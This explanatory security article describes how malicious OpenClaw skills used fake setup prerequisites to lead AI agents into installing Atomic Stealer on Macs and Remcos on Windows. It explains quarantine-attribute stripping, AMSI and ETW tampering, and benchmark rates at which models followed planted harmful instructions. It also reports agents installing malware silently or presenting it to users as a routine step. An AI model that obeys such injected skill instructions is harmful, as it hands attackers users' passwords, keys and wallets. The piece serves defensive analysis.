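# How malware uses AI agents to turn off operating system protections

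## The protections, and what an agent with a user's rights can change

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks on a computer. One of those tools is often a command line, the text interface programmers use to install software, move files and change settings. With it, an agent can set up a project or install a missing library without the user typing anything. During 2026, security researchers documented malware written for such agents. The attacks began with what looked like ordinary setup steps, and an agent that followed them removed one of the operating system's protections or ran a program that did. Some of the attacks delivered an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser sessions, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to an attacker.

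Attacks of this kind don't need a software bug, because several protections on Macs and Windows PCs are designed to let users with enough authority override them. The attacks depend on whose authority the agent's commands carry.

### How text becomes a command

A language model only produces text. The program around it, which developers often call the harness, gives the model a description of the available tools, and the model uses one by writing a short structured request that names the tool and the command to run. The harness extracts the request from the model's output, starts a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and passes the command to it. The harness then adds the shell's output to the text the model reads before writing its next request. Some harnesses require the user to approve every command, and others require approval only for certain ones. Users can often turn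 these approval requirements off.

The operating system plays no part until the shell starts. Like any new process, the shell inherits the account of the program that launched it, which is the account of the person who launched the agent. File permissions depend on that account, and by default the agent has no separate identity. The operating system therefore applies the same permission check to a command that the model composed, a command copied from a web page and a command that the user typed. These commands do differ in process ancestry, the record of which program started which, and much of the detection work on agents relies on it. Some harnesses also run the shell inside a sandbox, an environment enforced by the operating system that limits the files, network and settings the agent's commands can reach.

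9to5Mac (2026) reported that scammers had been persuading Mac users to paste a command into Terminal, the macOS command-line app, and that macOS treated the result as a legitimate action by the user. The same should hold when an agent runs the command, because the permission check depends on the account, not on who or what wrote the command.

Even when a user is an administrator, programs they start in the ordinary way can't change most system-wide settings without further approval. macOS asks for an administrator's password, and Windows shows a prompt from User Account Control (UAC), the component that grants a program administrator rights. An agent therefore starts without these rights unless somebody launched it from a window that already had them. It can also request them, and a user who has just asked for an installation has good reason to approve a prompt that appears during it.

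### Skills, prompt injection and the confused deputy

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Users and agents install skills from public skill marketplaces such as ClawHub. Many skills begin with setup steps, since a skill for an online service may need that service's command-line tool. An attacker can easily add a fake prerequisite to these steps, which is malware that the skill's instructions list as a dependency to install first. The skills that put an infostealer on the Macs of people using an agent called OpenClaw worked this way.

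Prompt injection is the more general problem. An attacker places instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives the user's request, the skill, the web page and the contents of a file as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but this only partly works. Malicious skills are difficult even for a well-trained model to handle. An agent can in principle treat everything on a web page as information, but a user installs a skill so that the agent will follow it. The agent would have to judge the individual steps, which look like those of any other installation.

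Computer security calls this situation the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it the right to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output. Every permission check worked as designed. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

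A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Someone who writes a malicious skill has no account on the victim's computer, but the agent runs under its user's account. Hardy's remedy was to make the request carry its own authority, so that the user would give the compiler the right to write to one particular file instead of just the file's name. This is harder to do with an agent, because people use agents largely to avoid working out in advance which files and settings a task will touch.

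### The protections on macOS

The quarantine attribute is metadata that macOS attaches to many downloaded files. It triggers a check by Gatekeeper, the component that verifies the signature and notarization of downloaded software before it first runs. *Who decides to quarantine files?* (2025), a post on the technical blog The Eclectic Light Company, found that, by default, apps in macOS 26 don't attach the attribute to files they create. Browsers and most other apps that download things opt in through a setting in their own signed configuration. Apple imposes the attribute on some others, including several BitTorrent clients, through a protected list that users can't edit. Files fetched with the most popular command-line downloader don't get the attribute, and neither do files that a program later unpacks from an archive fetched that way. According to the post, malware authors use this gap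 almost universally.

One command can remove the quarantine attribute from a file that has it, according to *Prevent Quarantine Attribute Stripping* by the Mac security vendor North Pole Security. The file's owner can run that command without administrator rights.

Gatekeeper acts when a user opens an app, a plug-in or an installer package downloaded from outside the App Store. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, it checks that the software comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarized it and that nobody has altered it since. It also asks the user for approval before the software opens for the first time. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* describes notarization as a scanning service. Developers submit their software to Apple, which scans it for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket that Gatekeeper can verify. No local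 command can create a ticket, whatever its rights, and Apple can revoke a ticket later.

In August 2026, The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you run code that hasn’t been notarised?* (2026) reported tests of apps with and without the quarantine attribute on fresh virtual machines running macOS 26.6.1. One app had an ad hoc signature, which shows that the code is intact but doesn't identify a developer. When the attribute was present, macOS refused to open the app and directed it to the Trash. When the attribute was absent, the app opened normally with no warning. Two other apps, one with a broken signature and one with none, did not run in any condition. macOS therefore required an intact signature whether or not the attribute was present, but required an identified developer and a notarization ticket only when it was.

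Tests suggest that Apple's statement that Gatekeeper can be "completely disabled" is out of date. The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026) found that the command that once disabled Gatekeeper now takes effect only after the user also changes a setting by hand in System Settings. The command needs administrator rights, and the two steps together only allow signed software that lacks notarization to run. A configuration profile has the same effect without the manual step. The log from the later test shows that Gatekeeper's assessment and a malware scan both still ran before the app opened. An attacker who controls an agent's commands could change the label on a single file far more easily than the system-wide setting.

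Users can also legitimately override Gatekeeper for one app at a time. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* directs them to a button in the Privacy & Security settings, which they can press after macOS has blocked an app, though an organisation that manages the Mac may restrict such settings. Since macOS 15, security software can receive an event when a user bypasses Gatekeeper to run a program, so administrators can collect a record of these overrides. They can't rely on this event for a file that never had the attribute, because Gatekeeper won't have blocked the file in the first place.

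XProtect is the antivirus built into macOS. It compares software with signatures of known malware when an app first launches, when an app changes on disk and when Apple updates the signatures. Apple states that XProtect checks software when it first opens, however it arrived, so a missing quarantine attribute doesn't by itself get malware past XProtect. Signatures match known malware and its close variants, so XProtect can miss new malware. The Eclectic Light Company found no direct way to turn off the launch scans or the periodic background scans in macOS 26.6.

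Apple has also extended XProtect to scripts. The Eclectic Light Company's *How XProtect is hunting scripts* (2026) traces the rules for AppleScript, the Mac's automation language, to an update of 4 November 2025. That update had two such rules, and by February 2026 there were 14. Apple added them in response to malware that begins with the user running a disguised command in Terminal.

macOS 26.4 added further defences against that style, and they make an instructive comparison with agents. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* lists three:

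- A warning appears when a user pastes text into Terminal from a browser, a messaging app or similar. It appears only if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days and the Mac has no common developer tools on it.
- When a user pastes a command into any terminal app, XProtect follows the processes that result. It can block them if they contact a known malicious source or behave like known malware.
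- XProtect scans every AppleScript before it runs, whether the script comes from a file or from memory.

Apple doesn't discuss agents in this account. The first two defences probably don't engage for an agent, because a harness normally passes its command directly to the shell and nobody pastes anything. The warning would be absent anyway on most programmers' machines, which is where coding agents run. The AppleScript scan should apply to agents, since it is part of the framework that runs the scripts.

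### The protections on Windows

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, is endpoint protection software, meaning that it blocks or reports malicious files and behaviour on a computer. It scans files as programs write or open them. Turning it off requires administrator rights, and so does adding an exclusion, which is a file, folder or process that Defender is set not to scan. For an attacker, adding an exclusion has an advantage over turning Defender off, because Defender keeps running and its status looks normal.

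ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) records that the infostealer Vidar made Defender ignore the common types of program file, that XLoader can exclude its own location, and that Raspberry Robin can exclude the whole main drive. In these older examples the malware adds the exclusions without an agent, whereas in the agent cases the agent adds them.

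Tamper protection is a setting that stops local users and programs, including administrators' programs, from changing or disabling endpoint protection. It also protects the list of exclusions on some machines, depending on how the organisation manages them.

The Mark of the Web is the Windows counterpart of the quarantine attribute, which MITRE ATT&CK describes as a hidden tag on files downloaded from the internet. Office opens tagged documents in a restricted view, and a component called SmartScreen checks tagged programs against a list of well-known ones and warns the user about the rest. As on the Mac, the program that saves the file has to attach the tag, and command-line downloaders commonly don't. A user who can write to the file can also remove the tag.

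Attackers disguise scripts, and the disguise comes off only when the script runs. The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) lets a program send the script to the installed security software at that moment and wait for the result. AMSI works only if the program running the script calls it and then acts on the result. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, considers this its biggest limitation in *Defensive Technology* (2024), a post on his blog text/plain. Most other security sensors run in the Windows kernel, or as code injected into other programs, and don't rely on the program to do either.

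Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)* lists PowerShell, Windows Script Host, Office macros and UAC among the components that call AMSI. Microsoft also notes that AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl, and that Defender uses AMSI only when script scanning is on. The lack of Python support matters because coding agents write and run a lot of Python. Defender can examine the text of a PowerShell script when an agent runs it, but for a Python script with the same effect, it has to rely on its file scans and on what the script does.

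Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) logs activity but doesn't block it. The kernel and individual programs use it to report events such as a process starting or a script running, and security products subscribe to those reports. If the events stop, the products lose some of their information about what is happening on the system.

AMSI and ETW are vulnerable because part of each runs in the memory of the program being monitored, and a program can normally alter its own memory without special rights. *Impair Defenses*, an older MITRE ATT&CK entry, describes the same weakness in many security products, which load their own modules into other programs' processes, where an attacker's code can undo them.

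The table sets out what each level of rights can change.

| Protection | With the user's own rights | With administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine attribute | Remove it from files the user owns | Remove it from other users' files |
| Gatekeeper | Override it by hand for one app, unless the organisation forbids this | Admit signed software without notarization across the system |
| Notarization | Nothing; only Apple issues tickets | Nothing |
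| XProtect | Nothing | No direct way to turn it off in macOS 26.6 |
| Defender and its exclusions | Nothing | Turn off scanning or add exclusions, where tamper protection allows |
| Tamper protection | Nothing | Turn it off by hand on a PC that no organisation manages |
| Mark of the Web | Remove it from files the user can write to | Remove it from other users' files |
| AMSI | Alter it inside a program the user has started | Turn off Defender's script scanning |
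| ETW | Alter it inside a program the user has started | Stop a system-wide recording |

### Three ways a protection can fail

The simplest of the three failures is that a command turns the protection off. The agent removes the quarantine attribute from a file, or adds an exclusion after its user has approved the prompt. This failure is the easiest for defenders to see. Process logs show the command with the agent among its ancestor processes, and a changed setting usually stays changed, so an administrator who reviews the exclusion list can find the new entry.

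In other attacks, the agent starts a program that disables AMSI or ETW within its own process. The agent's command may look like an ordinary installation. No setting changes and no command refers to a protection, so a tool that inspects only the agent's commands has little evidence of the attack. The damage is also narrower, because every other process on the machine keeps its protection. The attack still leaves an altered copy of a system component in memory and a process that doesn't produce the events it should. Lawrence observes that most techniques against AMSI require an attacker who has already partly compromised the PC, and that AMSI exists largely to prevent that first foothold. An agent that runs an attacker's program on request gives the attacker this foothold.

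Finally, a protection may never engage because the file or command arrived by a route it doesn't cover. A program downloaded from the command line has no quarantine attribute, a Python script doesn't pass through AMSI, and an agent runs commands without pasting them. Rules that detect tampering won't trigger, because nobody has tampered with anything. Defenders can only observe the download and the start of an unfamiliar program, both of which also happen in most legitimate installations.

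An attack can combine these methods. A cautious attacker might fetch a file in a way that leaves it unlabelled, then have the agent remove any label anyway.

### How ATT&CK classifies these actions

Defenders tag their detection rules with MITRE ATT&CK's technique numbers, and the relevant numbers changed in 2026. In 2025 copies of the catalogue, "Disable or Modify Tools" is T1562.001, a sub-technique of Impair Defenses under the heading Defense Evasion. In current copies it is T1685, a technique in its own right. The change came with version 19, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) dates to 28 April 2026 and describes as splitting Defense Evasion into two headings, Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, by the security software company Elastic, T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 merged into T1685, and the other sub-techniques of T1562 received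 new numbers. Rules and reports written before this release therefore use the retired numbers.

The catalogue's categories don't match the three ways of failing. T1685 covers both a command that adds a Defender exclusion and a program that alters AMSI or ETW in memory. Removing the quarantine attribute is also done with a command, but it belongs under Gatekeeper Bypass, T1553.001, which includes modifying file attributes. Evading the Mark of the Web is listed separately, as T1553.005. A download that never received a label fits these last two entries best, though the attacker has modified nothing.

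ATT&CK also classifies an action by its effect on the defence, whoever carries it out. One example under T1685 is Contagious Interview, a group that persuaded its victims to turn off the containers isolating its code and run the code directly on their machines. The same number would apply if an agent had turned off the containers, so an analyst can't tell from the number alone whether an agent was involved.

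## The OpenClaw skills that installed a password stealer on Macs

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, where it can run shell commands, change files and send network requests. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. OpenClaw and its skill marketplace, ClawHub, quickly became popular in early 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy.

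*From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) reported on 2 February that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub delivered malware. Jason Meller, who works for the password manager company 1Password, found the skill while browsing the marketplace. It looked like an ordinary Twitter tool, but its instructions began with a fake prerequisite called "openclaw-core". According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated download counts and ratings, so the skill's high ranking is weak evidence that many people had installed it.

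The skill was one of hundreds that used nearly identical tactics. A day earlier, *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, had disclosed and named a campaign of 335 such skills. On Macs they installed Atomic Stealer, also called AMOS, an infostealer whose developers rent it to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. Meller established only that his sample was a Mac infostealer, but it was very probably Atomic Stealer, because Antiy traced another skill that demanded "openclaw-core" to that malware.

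### From the skill's text to the running program

Meller counted five stages between the skill's text and the malware but deliberately left out the commands. Most of the technical detail comes from Koi, which traced a chain with the same structure in other skills from the campaign.

The attack started with the overview, which had instructions for installing the prerequisite on each operating system. The links in those instructions looked like links to documentation. An agent that loaded the skill received all of this text, including the odd requirement that a Twitter skill have an extra OpenClaw component from an outside site. Users could notice that requirement if they read the page, but those who just asked the agent to add the skill might never have seen it. Antiy found that some of the campaign's documents were 500 to 700 lines long, with the malicious links under headings such as "Prerequisites"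 or "Setup".

macOS had nothing to check at this point, since the attack was still only a text file. Antivirus software had little to check either. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined a "Yahoo Finance" skill from the publisher behind much of the campaign. VirusTotal runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and none of them flagged this one, because the package contained almost no code.

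Behind the link was a staging page, where the attackers had put a command for the agent to run. In Koi's examples, the page was on a public site for sharing text snippets. The command began by displaying an official-looking web address that it never contacted. In a related group of skills, the address appeared to be Apple's. The attackers had encoded the rest of the command as a string that looked meaningless to a person, but anyone can reverse this kind of encoding without a key. An agent could have decoded the command before running it, or treated the encoding as a reason to stop. macOS detected only a web request, and if the harness asked for approval, the user saw the reassuring address followed by the unreadable string.

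Using a separate page also let the attackers change what it delivered without editing the published skill, as Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, pointed out in an analysis covering February to May 2026. A review of the skill's text would therefore not cover what the link delivered a week later.

The agent ran the command, which decoded the hidden text and passed the result to a new shell. The encoding no longer hid anything from the operating system, so a process log would record a shell starting a downloader with a readable address. This was the last step at which the agent could see the relevant evidence.

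The decoded command then downloaded a second script from the attackers' server and passed it directly to the shell. A harness returns only what a command prints, so the script's contents never reached the model. A user reading the agent's transcript would not have seen them either. macOS could record another shell starting and an outgoing connection, which VirusTotal found was unencrypted.

That second script downloaded a program to a temporary folder, cleared its attributes (including any quarantine attribute), made it executable and started it. The agent's own commands therefore never mentioned a protection, and a monitor that checks only those commands would catch the decoding but miss the attributes being cleared. A process log would show both steps and that both processes descended from the agent.

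The removal was probably unnecessary, because the script used a command-line downloader, which doesn't normally attach the attribute. Among the older Mac malware listed in MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), CoinTicker used this kind of downloader, while Cuckoo Stealer and MacMa removed the attribute. The ClawHavoc script did both, which gave defenders an extra event to detect. North Pole Security publishes rules that block the most common ways of removing the attribute. Such a rule would probably have stopped the script, because in Koi's copy each step runs only if the previous one succeeded.

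### Why macOS rejected the program and still let it run

The security company Trend Micro also analysed the campaign, under its TrendAI brand. Its *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Used to Distribute Atomic macOS Stealer* found that macOS's security assessment tool rejected the program, but then describes the program running and asking for a password. According to Meller, the script removed the quarantine attribute so that Gatekeeper wouldn't examine the file. It isn't obvious why macOS rejected the program if the removal worked, or why the program ran if macOS rejected it.

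The most likely explanation is that the assessment tool and the launch check are separate. When someone runs the tool, it tests a file against Gatekeeper's rules and reports the result, but it doesn't stop the file from running. The stealer failed this test because it had only an ad hoc signature and so could not have been notarized. At launch, however, macOS enforces those rules on files that carry the quarantine attribute, and this file didn't have it.

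The Eclectic Light Company's tests of an app with an ad hoc signature fit this explanation, though the match isn't exact, because the stealer was a bare executable on an earlier version of macOS. TrendAI presents the rejection as one of several warnings that a victim would have had to ignore. But if this explanation is right, most victims never saw the rejection, because it appeared only when a researcher ran the tool.

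Meller also calls Gatekeeper the Mac's built-in anti-malware system, which conflates it with XProtect. In Apple's *Mac app security enhancements*, Gatekeeper, notarization and XProtect all help block malware, but only XProtect removes malware that has already run. XProtect still scans a program if its quarantine attribute has been removed or if a script starts it. macOS checks software at first launch even when another program starts it directly, according to WWDC Notes' *Advances in macOS Security*, a third-party summary of a 2019 Apple conference session.

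XProtect should therefore have scanned the stealer. Neither Meller nor TrendAI reports whether XProtect had a matching signature at the time. Other scanners often missed the malware. A 1Password screenshot, which AppleInsider reproduced on 3 February, shows that 8 of 64 security vendors flagged the file. Antiy reported that 26 of 65 flagged the sample it examined. These were probably different files, and the scans may have been days apart, so the higher figure doesn't show that detection was improving.

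### The password box and the Finder permission

Once running, the stealer displayed a dialog asking for the user's Mac password. The dialog came from the stealer rather than macOS, so the malware received whatever the user typed. Antiy found the dialog's text in the stealer's encrypted configuration. The request might not have looked unusual in the middle of an installation.

Besides giving access to the user's account, the password by default unlocks the user's keychain, where macOS stores saved passwords, certificates and private keys. If the user is an administrator, it also lets the malware make changes that need administrator rights. Until this point the attack had needed only the user's ordinary rights, and the user granted the rest by entering the password. Requiring a person to take part in the installation gave no protection here, because the attacker had written the question the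 person was answering.

macOS also displayed its own prompt requesting permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Finder can reach the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, which macOS otherwise guards with separate permission prompts. TrendAI notes that OpenClaw users may already have granted this permission. macOS saves the answer, and it generally treats a command-line program as part of the app that launched it. Someone who had let the agent control Finder to tidy up files could therefore have given the same permission to any program the agent started later. That user might never have seen the Finder prompt, which was the only genuine macOS prompt in TrendAI's account.

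The stealer then collected documents from those three folders, along with the keychain, Apple Notes, Telegram and Discord messages, and data saved in 19 browsers. It could also take files from around 150 cryptocurrency wallets and 17 desktop wallet programs. It compressed everything into an archive and uploaded it. It did not take the configuration files where developers often keep keys for AI services, and TrendAI couldn't explain why. An unrelated skill in Koi's audit, disguised as a weather tool, did steal a file of this kind from OpenClaw's own folder.

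TrendAI's endpoint sensors recorded the archive being created in a temporary folder and the attempt to upload it. The alerts linked the upload to an earlier event classed as disabling or modifying tools, but TrendAI doesn't say which action was classed that way. Its behavioural alerts began only when the program ran. If an organisation had turned on real-time file scanning, the scan could catch the program earlier, as it reached the disk.

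This variant of Atomic Stealer didn't install anything to relaunch itself, so restarting the Mac would have ended it, though by then it had probably stolen the passwords. But Unit 42 describes "auto-updater" skills in the early wave that registered a scheduled task, which kept contacting the attackers' server after the user had removed the skill. On those machines, an investigator had to check the scheduled tasks as well.

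### The agent as executor and as adviser

TrendAI tested how OpenClaw handled one of these skills with different models. With GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the agent sometimes installed the fake prerequisite silently, and at other times kept reminding the user to install it by hand, calling it a "driver".

As an executor, the agent runs the command itself. The user may see only the finished task, which may look normal and give them no reason to investigate. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, tested two kinds of attack. In the simpler kind, the harm occurs in the same session, and the agent also completed the user's task in 48.1% of the successful attacks.

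When the agent only advises, it reads the skill and passes on its instruction in its own words, perhaps as a standard installation step, and the user opens Terminal and pastes the command. Meller argues that this is dangerous even when an agent has no access to a shell, because the agent makes a risky step sound normal. The agent's summary also removes some of what might have made the user suspicious, such as clumsy wording or an unfamiliar site. Users tend to trust their own assistant more than a stranger's web page, and the attacker benefits from that trust.

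Detection and the protections that apply both depend on whether the agent ran the command or the user pasted it. If the agent ran it, the process log lists the agent among the malware's ancestors. If the user pasted it on the agent's advice, the log lists Terminal, and the agent's part is recorded only in its conversation history. The checks on pasted commands in macOS 26.4 could also apply in that case.

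It is unclear how often, in real infections, a person ran the malicious command and how often an agent did. Koi's example tells Mac users to copy a script and paste it into Terminal. Antiy describes the campaign as a development of ClickFix, an older trick that persuades people to run a command that supposedly fixes a problem. Meller and Unit 42, however, describe pages and instructions aimed at the agent. The same text can work on both people and agents. The reports give good evidence that agents could carry out the attack, but they analyse skills and malware samples, and none of them traces a real infection back to a command that an agent ran.

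### How other models responded

But TrendAI also found that with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the agent recognised the trick and stopped the installation. TrendAI attributes this to the model being more advanced.

These observations date from early 2026. TrendAI shows a screenshot for each model but doesn't say how many attempts it made. It also compares a recent model with one well over a year older. The comparison shows that the choice of model can change the outcome, but not how reliably either model behaves.

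*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from the same month, planted instructions in skills and ran agents on ordinary tasks that used them. One set contained 82 plainly harmful instructions, such as encrypting the user's files for ransom or downloading and running a script from a remote server. Opus 4.5 did fairly well but still carried out 15.9% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 carried out 18.3%, and the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, had the lowest rate at 8.5%, which suggests that more advanced models aren't always safer.

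Attackers also get more than one attempt, because they can upload hundreds of near-identical skills. In a similar test, Schmotz and colleagues placed each of 36 harmful instructions at five different positions in a skill. With GPT-5.2, 38.9% of the instructions succeeded at least once, and with Opus 4.5, 19.4% did. Schmotz and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the single-run rates, because the instructions and the scoring differed.

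SkillHarm, from June 2026, covers newer models. One of its categories, in which the skill leads the agent to download and install malware, is close to the OpenClaw case. The rates below are for attacks that take effect within a single session.

| Model | Attacks that installed malware |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5% |
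| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% |

Ning and colleagues ran each model once, in containers without internet access. They wrote the malicious skills themselves instead of taking them from ClawHub, and refined them to look natural, so these attacks were probably harder to spot than a plain instruction to install a prerequisite. Each model ran in a coding harness, usually its own developer's, so the figures reflect both the model and the harness. Even with these limitations, the wide range of results shows that not all newer models recognise these attacks. GPT-5.5 was newer than any model TrendAI tested, and it installed the malware in most runs.

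Some of the low figures also make the models look safer than they are, since an attack can fail because the agent never opened the poisoned file. Across all types of harm, single-session attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded 27.4% of the time, and this rose to 41.3% when Ning and colleagues counted only the runs in which it had engaged with the file. The skill that Meller found put the fake prerequisite at the very start, where an agent using the skill was very likely to read it, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to attacks like that one.

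The model's task also matters. VirusTotal used Gemini 3 Flash to review whole skills and summarise what they did from a security point of view. Its review of the "Yahoo Finance" skill correctly identified the instruction to download and run outside code. In Skill-Inject, Gemini 3 Flash was the agent doing the user's task, and it carried out 62.2% of the plainly harmful instructions. The skills were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model may be able to recognise a malicious step when asked to look for one, yet follow a similar step while doing another task.

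### How many skills were involved

For Koi's audit, the researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to check all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and he validated every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them in the ClawHavoc campaign. Many of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities or automatic updaters, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's. The six skills outside the campaign used different methods, including a remote-control backdoor hidden in otherwise working code.

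Other counts from the same month vary from 39 to more than 2,200.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Malicious skills from one publisher | 314 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Malicious packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | Malicious skills found as ClawHub passed 10,700 | 824 |
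| TrendAI | February | Skills that led OpenClaw to install a fake command-line tool | 39 |
| TrendAI | February | Malicious skills on GitHub | Over 2,200 |

The totals differ mostly because each company counted different things. TrendAI counted only skills that shared one fake tool, and its 39 overlap heavily with Koi's 341. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, so its total includes packages that the marketplace had already removed. The 314 skills VirusTotal counted and 677 of Antiy's packages came from the same publisher.

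TrendAI's figure of over 2,200 is the hardest to interpret. It covers GitHub, where the code of deleted ClawHub skills remained available, and TrendAI doesn't explain how it identified the skills or whether it counted copies separately. The figure can't be added to the other totals, and it doesn't show how many of the skills were available on ClawHub on a given day.

Some of the remaining difference between the counts is due to timing. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January and found that seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone. By 16 February Koi's count had more than doubled, but the marketplace had grown faster, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%. Unit 42 reports that the security company Bitdefender classed around 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks as malicious.

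These are all counts of skills, not infected Macs. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. But a download doesn't show that anyone followed the setup steps, and this total would also be too high if download counts were inflated.

After ClawHub removed or flagged the original skills and began screening new ones, an account published two skills on 17 May 2026 with the same kind of fake prerequisite, aimed at users of the trading site TradingView. The linked page again gave an encoded command, which fetched a different Mac infostealer from a new server. One of the two skills had passed ClawHub's automated checks. The server from the February campaign was still delivering malware more than three months after Koi's disclosure.

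## The DeepSeek-Claw skill on Windows

In March 2026, ThreatLabz, the research team at the security company Zscaler, identified a malicious OpenClaw skill on GitHub called "DeepSeek-Claw". It posed as an integration for the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader* (Wani, 2026) traces two infection paths from the skill's instructions. One installed Remcos, a commercial remote-access tool, on Windows. The other installed GhostLoader, an infostealer that runs on macOS, Linux and Windows. As in the campaign that put Atomic Stealer on Macs, the malware was presented as a setup step, but on Windows no command turned off a protection.

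### From an install command to Remcos

The skill's instruction file gave a one-line command for Windows. The command used PowerShell, a command shell, to start Windows Installer, the component that installs software packages. Windows Installer fetched a package from the attackers' server and installed it without opening a window. The line ended with a comment naming the skill. The comment had no effect on the computer, but it could reassure a user who read the command before approving it.

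An agent had less to examine here than in the Mac campaign, where it could have decoded the hidden text. The command downloaded and installed the package in a single step, so the agent had no chance to inspect the package first. The only warning signs in the command were the unfamiliar address and the request for a silent installation.

The package contained two files. One was a genuine copy of the video-conferencing program GoToMeeting, with its developer's valid digital signature. The other was a malicious library, a file of code for other programs to load, with the same name as a library GoToMeeting normally uses. Windows usually looks for libraries in a program's own folder first, so GoToMeeting loaded the attackers' version. Security researchers call this sideloading. The signature covers only the program's own file, so it stayed valid, and security software that trusts signed programs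 was less likely to check closely.

The library was a loader, code that starts other malware. It first looked for signs of analysis, including debuggers, virtual machines and a list of monitoring tools, and it quit if it found any of the listed tools. One listed tool was Sysmon, a free Microsoft program that many organisations run continuously to log activity. The attackers apparently preferred losing some victims to being observed, since the loader would not have started Remcos on a PC running Sysmon under the listed name, or where the agent ran inside some common types of virtual machine.

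If the checks found nothing, the loader disabled two Windows features within its own process: AMSI, which passes scripts to security software for scanning, and ETW, which reports activity. It then decrypted Remcos and ran it in memory. Remcos recorded keystrokes and the clipboard, stole browser session cookies and let the attackers run commands on the PC. With a stolen session cookie, an attacker can get into an account where the user has already logged in, without going through multi-factor authentication.

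Wani doesn't say whether the installation needed administrator rights, but the loader can disable AMSI and ETW within its own process without them. In the Remcos configuration that Zscaler recovered, the options to elevate privileges and disable UAC were both off.

### What defenders lose, and what evidence remains

Once malware has disabled AMSI in a process, every AMSI scan in that process comes back clean, and the program running a script continues as if the security software had approved it. Defenders also lose a record of the code that ran. Astle and Graeber's *Better know a data source* gives the example of a PowerShell process that downloads a program from a server and runs it in memory. Without AMSI, an analyst may have the server's address but no way to tell what ran.

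Disabling AMSI may have mattered less in this campaign than Zscaler's account suggests. Wani writes that it got the decrypted Remcos past local memory scanners. But AMSI scans only what a program submits to it, and GoToMeeting isn't among the components that text/plain lists as submitting content by default. Remcos is also compiled code, not a script, so it isn't clear what AMSI would have scanned. The loader may have disabled it as a precaution.

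AMSI was still working when PowerShell ran the original command, so Defender could have examined the command's text, but it would have found only an instruction to install a package.

Without ETW, security products no longer receive the events the process would have reported about itself. The Windows kernel still reports the start of a process, and if the attackers used Remcos to open PowerShell, the new process would have working copies of AMSI and ETW until something disabled them there too. *Exploiting OpenClaw*, an analysis by the security company CyCraft based on Zscaler's, is therefore too broad in describing the loss of ETW as blinding defenders.

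Much of the evidence therefore survives:

- The process log shows PowerShell starting Windows Installer with a web address. If an agent ran the command, the agent appears among the ancestors.
- GoToMeeting turns up on a PC whose user may never have installed it, and it loads a library that its developer didn't sign.
- While the process runs, security software can compare the system components in its memory with the originals on disk.
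- The network log shows an encrypted connection to the attackers' server. It probably comes from the GoToMeeting process, because the configuration had injection into other processes turned off.
- The configuration also told Remcos to keep its log in a file that was neither encrypted nor hidden, so an investigator might be able to read some of what it captured.

Windows Installer does much of its work through a background service, so GoToMeeting may appear in the process log as a descendant of that service rather than of the agent. An investigator would then have to connect GoToMeeting to the agent by their timing and the package they share.

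It's also uncertain whether Remcos would have survived a restart. CyCraft states that Remcos added itself to the programs Windows starts at login. Its configuration lists such startup entries, but the main installation option is off. A PC without a startup entry may therefore still have been infected.

### Disabling a protection and starting a program that does

In the Mac campaign, the command that removed the quarantine attribute was in a downloaded script rather than among the agent's own commands, but a rule enforced across the whole Mac could still have blocked it.

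DeepSeek-Claw didn't use a command to disable security protections at any stage. The agent, if there was one, issued only an install command, and the program it installed disabled AMSI and ETW by changing its own memory. A filter for security-disabling commands would have had nothing to block, even if it inspected every command on the PC.

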